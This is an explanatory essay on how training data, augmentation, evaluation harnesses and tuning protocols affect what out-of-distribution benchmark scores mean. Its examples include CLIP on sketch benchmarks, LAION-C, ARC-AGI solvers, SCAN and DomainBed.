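### Removing the near copies

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for test images in LAION-400M, a public web collection often used to train CLIP models. They found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model was right on 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in LAION, but on 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

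That correlation could arise because common objects are both easier to recognise and more often copied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed similar images and retrained the model. They measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP feature vectors. They then removed a LAION image x if, for any test image t,

s(t, x) > max s(t, z),

where the maximum runs over all ImageNet training images z. After this, LAION contained nothing closer to a test image than ImageNet did. They started from a deduplicated LAION of about 200 million images and added ImageNet itself, so that both collections had the same nearest neighbours.

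For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million similar images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, removing similar images changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

An ordinary ImageNet model with CLIP's accuracy on standard photographs would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage over such a model was about 36 points before the near copies were removed and 31 points after, so they account for only about 15% of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity to the test images is not the main cause of the advantage, and pointed instead to the scale and diversity of the training data.

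They also acknowledged that if the test contained a sketch of a dog, their rule removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs in the training data. Removing every sketch would have required a classifier that could recognise sketches, and they doubted that anyone could clearly define what counts as one. For example, it is unclear whether a photograph of a tattoo should count.

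### Removing the whole style

A year later, much the same group built that classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. Tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back counted as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels and made them strict enough that 98% of the validation images accepted for a category belonged there.

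The classifiers labelled 57 million images in the deduplicated LAION as natural (LAION-Natural) and 16 million as renditions (LAION-Rendition). Renditions therefore made up at least 7.9% of the collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The pruned dataset from 2023 still contained at least 11 million renditions.

The benchmarks were also mixed. Of 1,000 hand-labelled images from the painting domain of DomainNet, another multi-style dataset, 101 were natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore cleaned the test sets too, then trained CLIP models from scratch on different collections of 57 million images. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

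| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample. The ratio of their accuracies was around 0.4 on most rendition test sets and hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs alone seem unlikely to close the gap.

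The comparison with the random sample is partly confounded because the strict classifiers also discarded many ambiguous images. The mixed collections, which are LAION-Natural with some photographs replaced by renditions, address this problem. Replacing 13 million photographs was enough to raise accuracy on renditions by 23 points, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than one point.

The measurements in the two papers are compatible, although the 2024 paper describes itself as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. Near copies of the test images contribute little to CLIP's scores on renditions, while other images in the same style contribute a lot. A model can apparently learn what sketches look like from sketched cats and what dogs look like from photographs, and then recognise a sketched dog. This is real generalisation, but it is much easier than recognising a sketch without having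 trained on any. The 2023 explanation that these scores come from scale and diversity in general has to change.

Training on photographs somewhat improves accuracy on renditions. The model trained only on natural images still scored far above chance on them. In another experiment, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

The retraining also leaves part of CLIP's robustness unexplained. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION samples, so renditions do not explain why CLIP does well on unusual photographs. The web may contain many photographs of chairs from odd angles, which would prepare a model for ObjectNet as sketches prepare it for sketch benchmarks. Testing this would require a classifier that detects odd angles.

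### Distortions designed to be absent from the web

The same doubt applies to ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of its corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar corruptions for models trained on such data, and they built a replacement from six artificial distortions:

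- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, slanted strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

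Each distortion has five intensities, and the model chooses among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair.

Li and colleagues measured an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, so LAION-C's distortions are less like the web collection on average. But FID is largely a distance between averages, and Mintun and colleagues found that such distances predict error poorly when a few training images match the test. If one in a thousand images in LAION-400M were a photo mosaic, a model would have trained on 400,000 mosaics, but the FID would barely change.

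Li and colleagues also point out that LAION-C is harder for models. Across the 58 models they tested, scores levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C and varied widely on LAION-C. But difficulty is weak evidence that a test is new to a model, because a picture almost entirely covered in stickers is hard to recognise even for someone who has seen many like it.

To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, the LAION-C researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. This is equivalent to rotating the training digits in Rotated MNIST. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, over 11,400 trials in total. In each trial, the participant saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. In the table, the best model and the best person are chosen separately for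 each distortion, with the model chosen from the 18 that have published scores.

| Distortion | Best person | Best model | Transformer before fine-tuning | Transformer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
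| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Fine-tuning raised the transformer's average from 57% to 88%, so the images contain enough information for a much higher score. The gain also shows how much familiarity with the distortions can raise scores. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, and ImageNet-C's designers made a similar request about their benchmark.

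The best models roughly matched the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and clearly beat them on the other three distortions. The strongest model averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person on each distortion and 47.0% for the average participant. Two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. The results suggest that recent progress isn't limited to distortions that models have trained on, which Li and colleagues find reassuring.

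The comparison with people should be treated with caution. When stickers hide nearly all of an object, a model may be identifying the class from scraps of background, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it can recognise the object. Li and colleagues also found that models and people tend to make different mistakes.

The training method may also have partly prepared some models for the distortions, even if no web image did. Some of the strongest models learned by filling in hidden patches of images, which Li and colleagues suggest helps with stickers and shapes. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because BEiT-v2 was also trained this way and scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

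### Unfamiliar or realistic?

Designers who avoid everything on the web are pushed towards images that nobody needs to classify. Li and colleagues accept that truly new corruptions may have to be highly artificial, and describe LAION-C as a proxy for unseen challenges. Whether it is a good proxy is an open question, because a delivery robot, for example, will encounter rain and glare but is unlikely to encounter a street that looks like a mosaic of small photographs.

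The main argument for LAION-C as a measuring tool is that it separates models well. Among nine models pretrained on a larger LAION collection, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. This wide spread makes differences between models easier to detect, but those differences may not matter in deployment. In 2020, robustness to the more ordinary distortions in ImageNet-C was a weak predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The same comparison would be needed to tell whether LAION-C is a better predictor.

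ImageNet-C may also be more useful for ranking models than its high scores suggest. For 40 fairly robust models, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

Retraining on a restricted collection, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, allows a test to be both unfamiliar and realistic. People want models to recognise sketches and paintings, and these are unfamiliar to a model trained on LAION-Natural. But this only works for researchers who have the resources to train the model themselves. They can use it to study how a training method generalises, but it can't make sketches unfamiliar to a finished commercial model whose training data are secret.

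Another option is to test on new photographs, since a picture taken after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. However, the 2023 and 2024 experiments suggest that this offers limited protection. Most of CLIP's advantage on renditions remained after near copies of the test images were removed from the training data, and it disappeared only when other images in the same style were removed too.

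### Broad data as a solution

One can also reply that this is not a problem, because a model that recognises sketches is still useful to its users even if it learned to do so by training on sketches. Fang and colleagues' results support this view. They found that more diverse training data improved robustness to natural shifts, where years of work on algorithms had achieved little. The mixed collections in the 2024 experiments show how easily this improvement can be achieved. Yu and colleagues agree that a developer who wants the highest accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights available. Their stricter protocol is only for comparing how well algorithms generalise from the training domains.

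The reply is convincing for any shift that the data cover. It is weaker in fields such as medicine, where Yu and colleagues note that cost and privacy make diverse data hard to collect. For example, web data may not include slides from a hospital's new scanner.

A high score on ImageNet-Sketch supports the claim that a web-trained model can classify sketches. It doesn't support the stronger claims that people have made for CLIP, because it provides little evidence of how the model would handle a style missing from its training data. The best available estimate of that is the 17.8% that CLIP scored on renditions after training only on natural images.

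## Does the same problem arise in reasoning and language tests?

CLIP's web training data prepared it for sketch benchmarks, mostly without copies of the test sketches. A language model's training data can prepare it for a reasoning test in much the same way. People who build puzzle solvers also use augmentation, including the rotations that DomainBed excludes for Rotated MNIST. Whether this spoils a test depends on what the test holds out. Rotated MNIST holds out an angle, ARC-AGI holds out the rule behind a puzzle, and SCAN, which uses an artificial command language, holds out a combination of words.

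### How solvers multiply a grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consist of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the rule might be that red squares slide right until they hit a wall. The solver then has to apply the rule to one more grid.

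A few pairs provide little training data, so entrants make more by rotating, reflecting and recolouring all the grids of a puzzle in the same way. If red squares slide right in the original puzzle, a quarter turn clockwise and a swap of red and blue produce a puzzle in which blue squares slide down. There are eight combinations of rotation and reflection and 10! = 3,628,800 ways to permute ten colours, so one puzzle has up to about 29 million versions.

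In test-time training, a solver trains on transformed versions of a puzzle after receiving it. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) describes a procedure that picks one of the puzzle's solved pairs as a fake test, transforms the whole puzzle at random, and trains the model to produce the fake test's output. The procedure never uses the answer to the real test. With ten random transformations for each pair, the evaluation puzzles yielded about 12,000 training puzzles.

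Many solvers also transform the puzzle when they make predictions. If E is the set of solved pairs, x the test input and M the model, the final answer is the most common value of

g⁻¹(M(g(E), g(x)))

over many transformations g. In words, the solver transforms the puzzle, predicts an output and undoes the transformation, then repeats this with other transformations and takes a vote. Correct predictions all agree once they are back in the original orientation and colours, whereas mistakes often differ.

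In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) measured what the vote contributes. A single rotation, flip or transposition (swapping rows and columns) helped only modestly, but combining their predictions improved results markedly. Voting in two stages worked better than a single vote over all the predictions, and came close to the best possible result of picking the correct answer whenever it appears among them.

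The ARC Prize Foundation reports that test-time training reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the 2024 ARC Prize competition. The foundation partly attributes the success of the top entries in 2024 and 2025 to test-time adaptation and data augmentation.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted wide attention because it solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with only 27 million parameters. Its developers credited its brain-inspired architecture, which has a slow and a fast module. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize considers the nine-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 large but normal, since a model overfitted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less.

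An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM, so the architecture mattered little. Augmentation mattered much more. HRM's developers made 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, but 300 gave nearly the same accuracy, and 30 came within 4% of the maximum. Training on the altered versions was more important than voting over many of them. Akyürek and colleagues found a larger benefit from voting, perhaps because they started from a pretrained language model, whereas HRM is a tiny network trained from scratch.

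HRM was trained on the solved pairs of 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 from training, accuracy fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the score comes from training on the solved pairs of the puzzles HRM is tested on. ARC Prize doesn't regard this as leakage, because the test pairs stay out of training. That seems right, since a human solver also studies the solved pairs.

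However, HRM's input is a grid and a code that identifies the puzzle and the transformation, not those pairs. It has to learn what each code means in training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't trained on. The 41% is good evidence that a small network can learn a puzzle's rule from augmented examples, but not that HRM has learned a general skill it could apply to a new puzzle without more training.

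### Why rotation doesn't reveal the rule

Let f be the hidden rule and g a transformation. A solved pair (x, f(x)) becomes (g(x), g(f(x))), which follows the rule

f_g = g ∘ f ∘ g⁻¹.

This means undoing the transformation, applying the original rule and transforming the result again. Suppose that in every solved pair the wall happens to be three cells away from the red square. A second rule, "red squares move three cells to the right", then fits the pairs as well as the correct one. It also fits every rotated and recoloured copy, so no number of copies can show which rule is right. Augmentation gives the network more training examples and makes it less likely to rely on particular colours or directions, but all the information about the rule comes from the original pairs. On Rotated MNIST, by contrast, rotating the training images produces exactly the missing angle.

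Solvers use some prior knowledge of ARC-AGI, namely that a rotated or recoloured puzzle is still a valid puzzle, which is also true of the hidden puzzles. Using this knowledge would undermine a claim that the network had discovered the symmetry for itself, but not a claim that the solver can find unfamiliar rules.

Generating new puzzles with new rules is more problematic, because those rules may include ones used in the hidden test. To support its suspicion that language models have trained on such puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation cites a reasoning transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In it, the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model had encountered ARC-AGI data. But the colour code is public, so the transcript is much weaker evidence that the model trained on generated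 puzzles.

### Harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. If a level takes a model a actions and the human baseline is h, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The final score gives later levels more weight and averages over all the games.

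A language model plays the games through a harness, software that sends it each frame and passes on its moves. Someone who knows the games can build that knowledge into the harness. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation's official leaderboard therefore excludes scores on those games and uses hidden games designed to be different from them.

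The foundation also wants to discount systems prepared for ARC-AGI-3 in general, either by training on lookalike games or by using a harness with suitable strategies. It says it wants to measure developer-aware generalisation, which means generalisation to situations that are new to both the system and its developer. At launch, it planned to give every model the same short prompt and no special harness.

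The foundation bases this policy partly on an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concludes that success on familiar games doesn't transfer to unfamiliar ones. But as described, neither game was among the original three, so the example suggests that transfer is very uneven rather than absent.

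Even a minimal harness involves choices that affect the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see a record of recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

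OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format are off limits. He accepts general settings available to every user, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

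### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses under separate labels. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own context management, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows scores for OpenAI's newest model on hidden games in September 2026, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

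| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The adapter adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort.

The adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, doesn't tell the model a game's rules, goal or winning strategy. The gap between the harnesses therefore reflects better memory during play, not prior knowledge of the test. The scoring formula probably widens the gap, because a model that loses track of what it has learned wastes actions, and the formula squares the loss in efficiency. OpenAI examined its earlier model's failures on ARC-AGI-3 before recommending these settings, so knowledge of the benchmark influenced the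 choice. But OpenAI was already using both settings in its ordinary products, so recommending them was very different from writing a strategy for the games.

The higher score is still easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

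Neither score shows whether Astra trained on similar games. The same doubt arose in July about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% and, unlike earlier models, was developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. When a Witness game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games but doesn't show which data Anthropic used.

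ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and hidden games, but this is difficult without knowing what gap to expect. The foundation describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its paper, but as harder in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which fits the paper's description better.

### Producing the missing commands in SCAN

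SCAN is closer to Rotated MNIST, because augmentation can produce the test examples themselves. Lake and Baroni introduced it in 2018 in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It contains about 20,000 artificial commands, each paired with a sequence of actions that carries it out. For instance, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "run and jump" becomes RUN JUMP. A small grammar generates every command, so the designers know exactly which combinations they left out of training.

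When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, recurrent neural networks got more than 99% of the test commands right. In another split, "jump" appeared in the training data only as a command by itself, while other verbs also appeared in longer commands. The networks had to combine "jump" with patterns learned from "walk" and "run", and the best one got only 1.2% of the test commands right. When combinations with "turn left" were held out in the same way, accuracy was 90.3%. The action for turning left also occurs in other training commands, such as "walk left", so the network had already used it in longer sequences.

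In *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (2020), Andreas proposed a way to fill in the missing combinations. The method treats two fragments as interchangeable if they appear in the same context somewhere in the training data. In SCAN, "walk" and "jump" both occur as complete commands, so the method can take "walk twice" and its output WALK WALK, replace the verb and its action, and add "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP to the training data. This raised a standard network's accuracy on the "jump" test from 0% to 87%.

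The augmented training data then contains many of the supposedly unseen commands, with their correct answers, so the higher score no longer shows that the network can combine familiar words in a new way. The score is still fair evidence about the augmentation and the network together, because the method found the substitution in the training data using a general assumption about language, without using the fact that "jump" was the held-out word. It would not be fair evidence even of that if a developer had looked up the held-out word and written the missing commands by hand.

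The assumption that words found in the same context are interchangeable works well on SCAN because its grammar treats verbs that way. Natural language is less regular. "Train" and "cold" share a context in "she caught a train" and "she caught a cold", but swapping them turns "the train was late" into "the cold was late". In Andreas's experiments, the method reduced errors by as much as 87% on SCAN but by 16% on translating natural questions into formal queries. It reduced the perplexity of simple language models, a measure of how badly they predict text, by only about 1%.

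Shaw, Chang, Pasupat and Toutanova examined this gap more broadly in their 2021 paper *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*. They made new training and test splits from questions that people had written, holding out combinations as SCAN does. Strong existing methods did not do well across both the artificial and the natural tests. Specialised methods performed poorly on varied wording, while general pretrained models handled it but struggled with new combinations.

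Their own system first tries a grammar learned from the training data and passes anything the grammar can't handle to T5, a pretrained language model. It scored perfectly on SCAN and improved on earlier methods in several of the natural tests, but fell well short of a perfect score on those. A perfect score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence of how a method will handle new combinations in ordinary questions.

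### Training on the test task

Language model developers can benefit from knowing what a test is like, even without a formula for the missing questions, by adding other multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems to the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt study this practice, which they call *training on the test task*. They distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves and don't consider it malpractice. But it makes models hard to compare if some have trained on the test task much more than others.

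They compared more than 50 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of larger training runs from that of more recent training, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C the computing power used for pretraining, c the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, r the accuracy from guessing, and ε the remaining error. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and more than twice that on GSM8K.

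Then they fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, such as multiple-choice questions for MMLU, and tested them again, which is the equal-knowledge check applied to language models. The older models improved much more, and the newer models no longer had a statistically significant advantage. Fine-tuning only some of the older models produced a gap between them and the other older models similar to the original gap between new and old.

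Two other tests, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (unrelated to Chollet's ARC) and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method, but one appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. This suggests that the advantage came partly from learning how to answer that kind of question, rather than from knowing more about the subjects.

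The same practice affects claims about emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Small models score near chance on MMLU, but models fine-tuned on the task start to improve at a much smaller size. Part of the sudden jump therefore seems to occur because small models have some of the relevant knowledge but haven't learned the question format.

In 2025, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Without it, benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they were meant to measure similar skills. The rankings agreed much better after each model had received the same training for a benchmark.

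This is good evidence that uneven preparation had distorted the original rankings. But the corrected score doesn't suit every purpose, because fine-tuning changes the model. Someone choosing a model to use as released may care more about how well it answers without further training, even if its developer achieved this with many practice questions. Outsiders also can't apply the correction to a commercial model unless its provider lets them fine-tune it.

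## How do dataset and protocol choices change what a score means?

Fine-tuning every language model on the same task data changed how the models ranked. Rankings on image benchmarks also depend on more than the algorithms being compared, including which domains a dataset contains, whether the domains share examples, and which data the developer uses for tuning. On Colored MNIST, IRM either ties with ERM or leads it by almost 12 points, depending only on the tuning data.

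### What varies between domains

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, some features, such as a new rotation angle, appear only in the training data or only in the test data. In a correlation shift, the same features appear in both, but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in Colored MNIST.

Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, and z a feature that doesn't determine the label. Let S be the values of z that occur in only one of the distributions and T the values that occur in both. The two measures are

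D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Both range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to values of z that are rare in either distribution.

Suppose Rotated MNIST holds out 0 degrees for testing and z is the angle. No angle occurs in both training and test, so D_div is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 and D_cor is 0. For a correlation shift, suppose half the digits are red and half green in both training and test, but colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. D_div is then 0. For each colour, each of the two labels changes in probability by 0.8, so D_cor is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

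Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real photographs, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell whether a labelled image comes from the training or the test data, and use the features it learns as z. On coloured digits similar to those in the example, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67, which fell to zero as they made the test colours match the training colours. When they made the test digits blue instead, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93.

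By this method, PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 mainly have diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts) mainly have correlation shift. Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on these seven datasets. On each dataset, an algorithm scored +1 if its accuracy was above ERM's standard error range, −1 if it was below it, and 0 if it was within it. The table shows the total scores for some of the algorithms and their accuracies on the three correlation-shift datasets.

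| Algorithm | Diversity-shift score | Correlation-shift score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |

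No algorithm beat ERM on both diversity shift and correlation shift. Three did better than ERM on diversity shift but worse on correlation shift, and two did the reverse. A paper that tested only one kind of shift could therefore report an improvement that disappears on the other.

The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the scores suggest. GroupDRO and VREx got their +1 entirely from Colored MNIST, and they performed about as well as ERM on the more realistic CelebA and NICO. MMD scored +2 by gaining 0.2 to 0.5 points on three datasets, although it lost 4.3 points on Terra Incognita and its average accuracy was below ERM's. Ye and colleagues also tuned on test-domain data for Colored MNIST and CelebA but not for the diversity-shift datasets, so the two groups of datasets differ in more than the kind of shift.

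Language models show a similar inconsistency. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether a model that does well on one shifted test set also does well on others. It removes the part of each score predicted by accuracy on unshifted data, then correlates what remains. The correlation is positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the same pair can give opposite signs for different models.

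### Changes in the images and changes in the labels

Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, use a different pair of measures. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs appear, and concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input. They measure covariate shift as

M_cov = max |L_train(h₁, h₂) − L_test(h₁, h₂)|,

where L is the average disagreement between two classifiers h₁ and h₂ on the inputs of a domain, and the maximum runs over all pairs of classifiers in some class. For concept shift, they take the labelling rules of the two domains and measure how often they disagree, once on the training inputs and once on the test inputs.

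Correlation shift can occur without concept shift. If most training photographs of cows show grass and most test photographs show sand, the background's relation to the label changes, but a cow on sand is still a cow. Colored MNIST has both kinds of shift because of its label noise. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that it is the only DomainBed dataset in which the domain affects how images relate to labels.

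For example, take a digit whose shape and colour both suggest the same label. In the +90% domain, that label is correct with probability

0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 96%.

In the −90% domain, the probability is only 25%, so the best answer for an identical picture changes.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should have large covariate shift and small concept shift, because training can't prepare a model for a labelling rule that appears only in the test. They estimate nearly equal covariate shift for NICO++ (0.338) and PACS (0.325), but the larger of the two concept-shift values is 0.192 for NICO++ and 0.537 for PACS. The same researchers designed NICO++ and the measures, so the comparison in its favour isn't independent evidence.

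### Which examples the domains share

The original Rotated MNIST reuses the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a network trains on a particular handwritten 7 at five angles and is then tested on that same 7 at the sixth. It might answer correctly because it recognises this 7, even if it couldn't read an unfamiliar 7 at that angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this reuse as a leak, and DomainBed avoids it by giving each angle about 11,667 digits of its own.

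We can't tell from published scores how much the reuse helped. DomainBed removed it but also supplied many more distinct digits, which should raise accuracy. Its ERM baseline scored 98.0%, while the best method in the 2015 experiments averaged 87.6%. More data and better training evidently outweighed any advantage from the reuse. To measure that advantage directly, one could train a network on 1,000 digits, then compare its accuracy at the angle left out of training on those same digits and on 1,000 others.

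Test conditions can safely share examples with each other, as they do in ImageNet-C, as long as none of the examples appear in training.

### How hyperparameters are chosen

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of IRM's penalty. Normally, a developer tries several settings and keeps the one that works best on held-back data from the same distribution as the test. Domain generalisation rules out such data, so the developer has to assume something about the test domain. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm without a selection method as incomplete. They compare three methods:

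- Training-domain validation holds back 20% of each training domain, pools these examples and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one left out. The developer keeps the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains come from the same wider population of domains.
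- Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test domain.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. With oracle selection, it allowed one evaluation on the test domain per setting, at the end of training. Even with this limit, the paper doesn't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark. The table shows average accuracies from the 2020 version of the paper, over the three domains of Colored MNIST and over all seven DomainBed datasets.

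| Selection method | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM scores 0.2 points below ERM with training-domain selection and 11.7 points above it with oracle selection, even though the algorithms, data and range of settings are the same.

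The way Colored MNIST is built explains why. When the benchmark holds out the −90% domain, a model that relies on colour reaches about 85% accuracy on validation data from the two training domains, while a model that relies on shape reaches at most 75%, so a developer using training-domain selection would discard the shape model even if IRM had produced one. On the test domain, the colour model reaches 10% and the shape model up to 75%, so a developer using oracle selection would keep the shape model.

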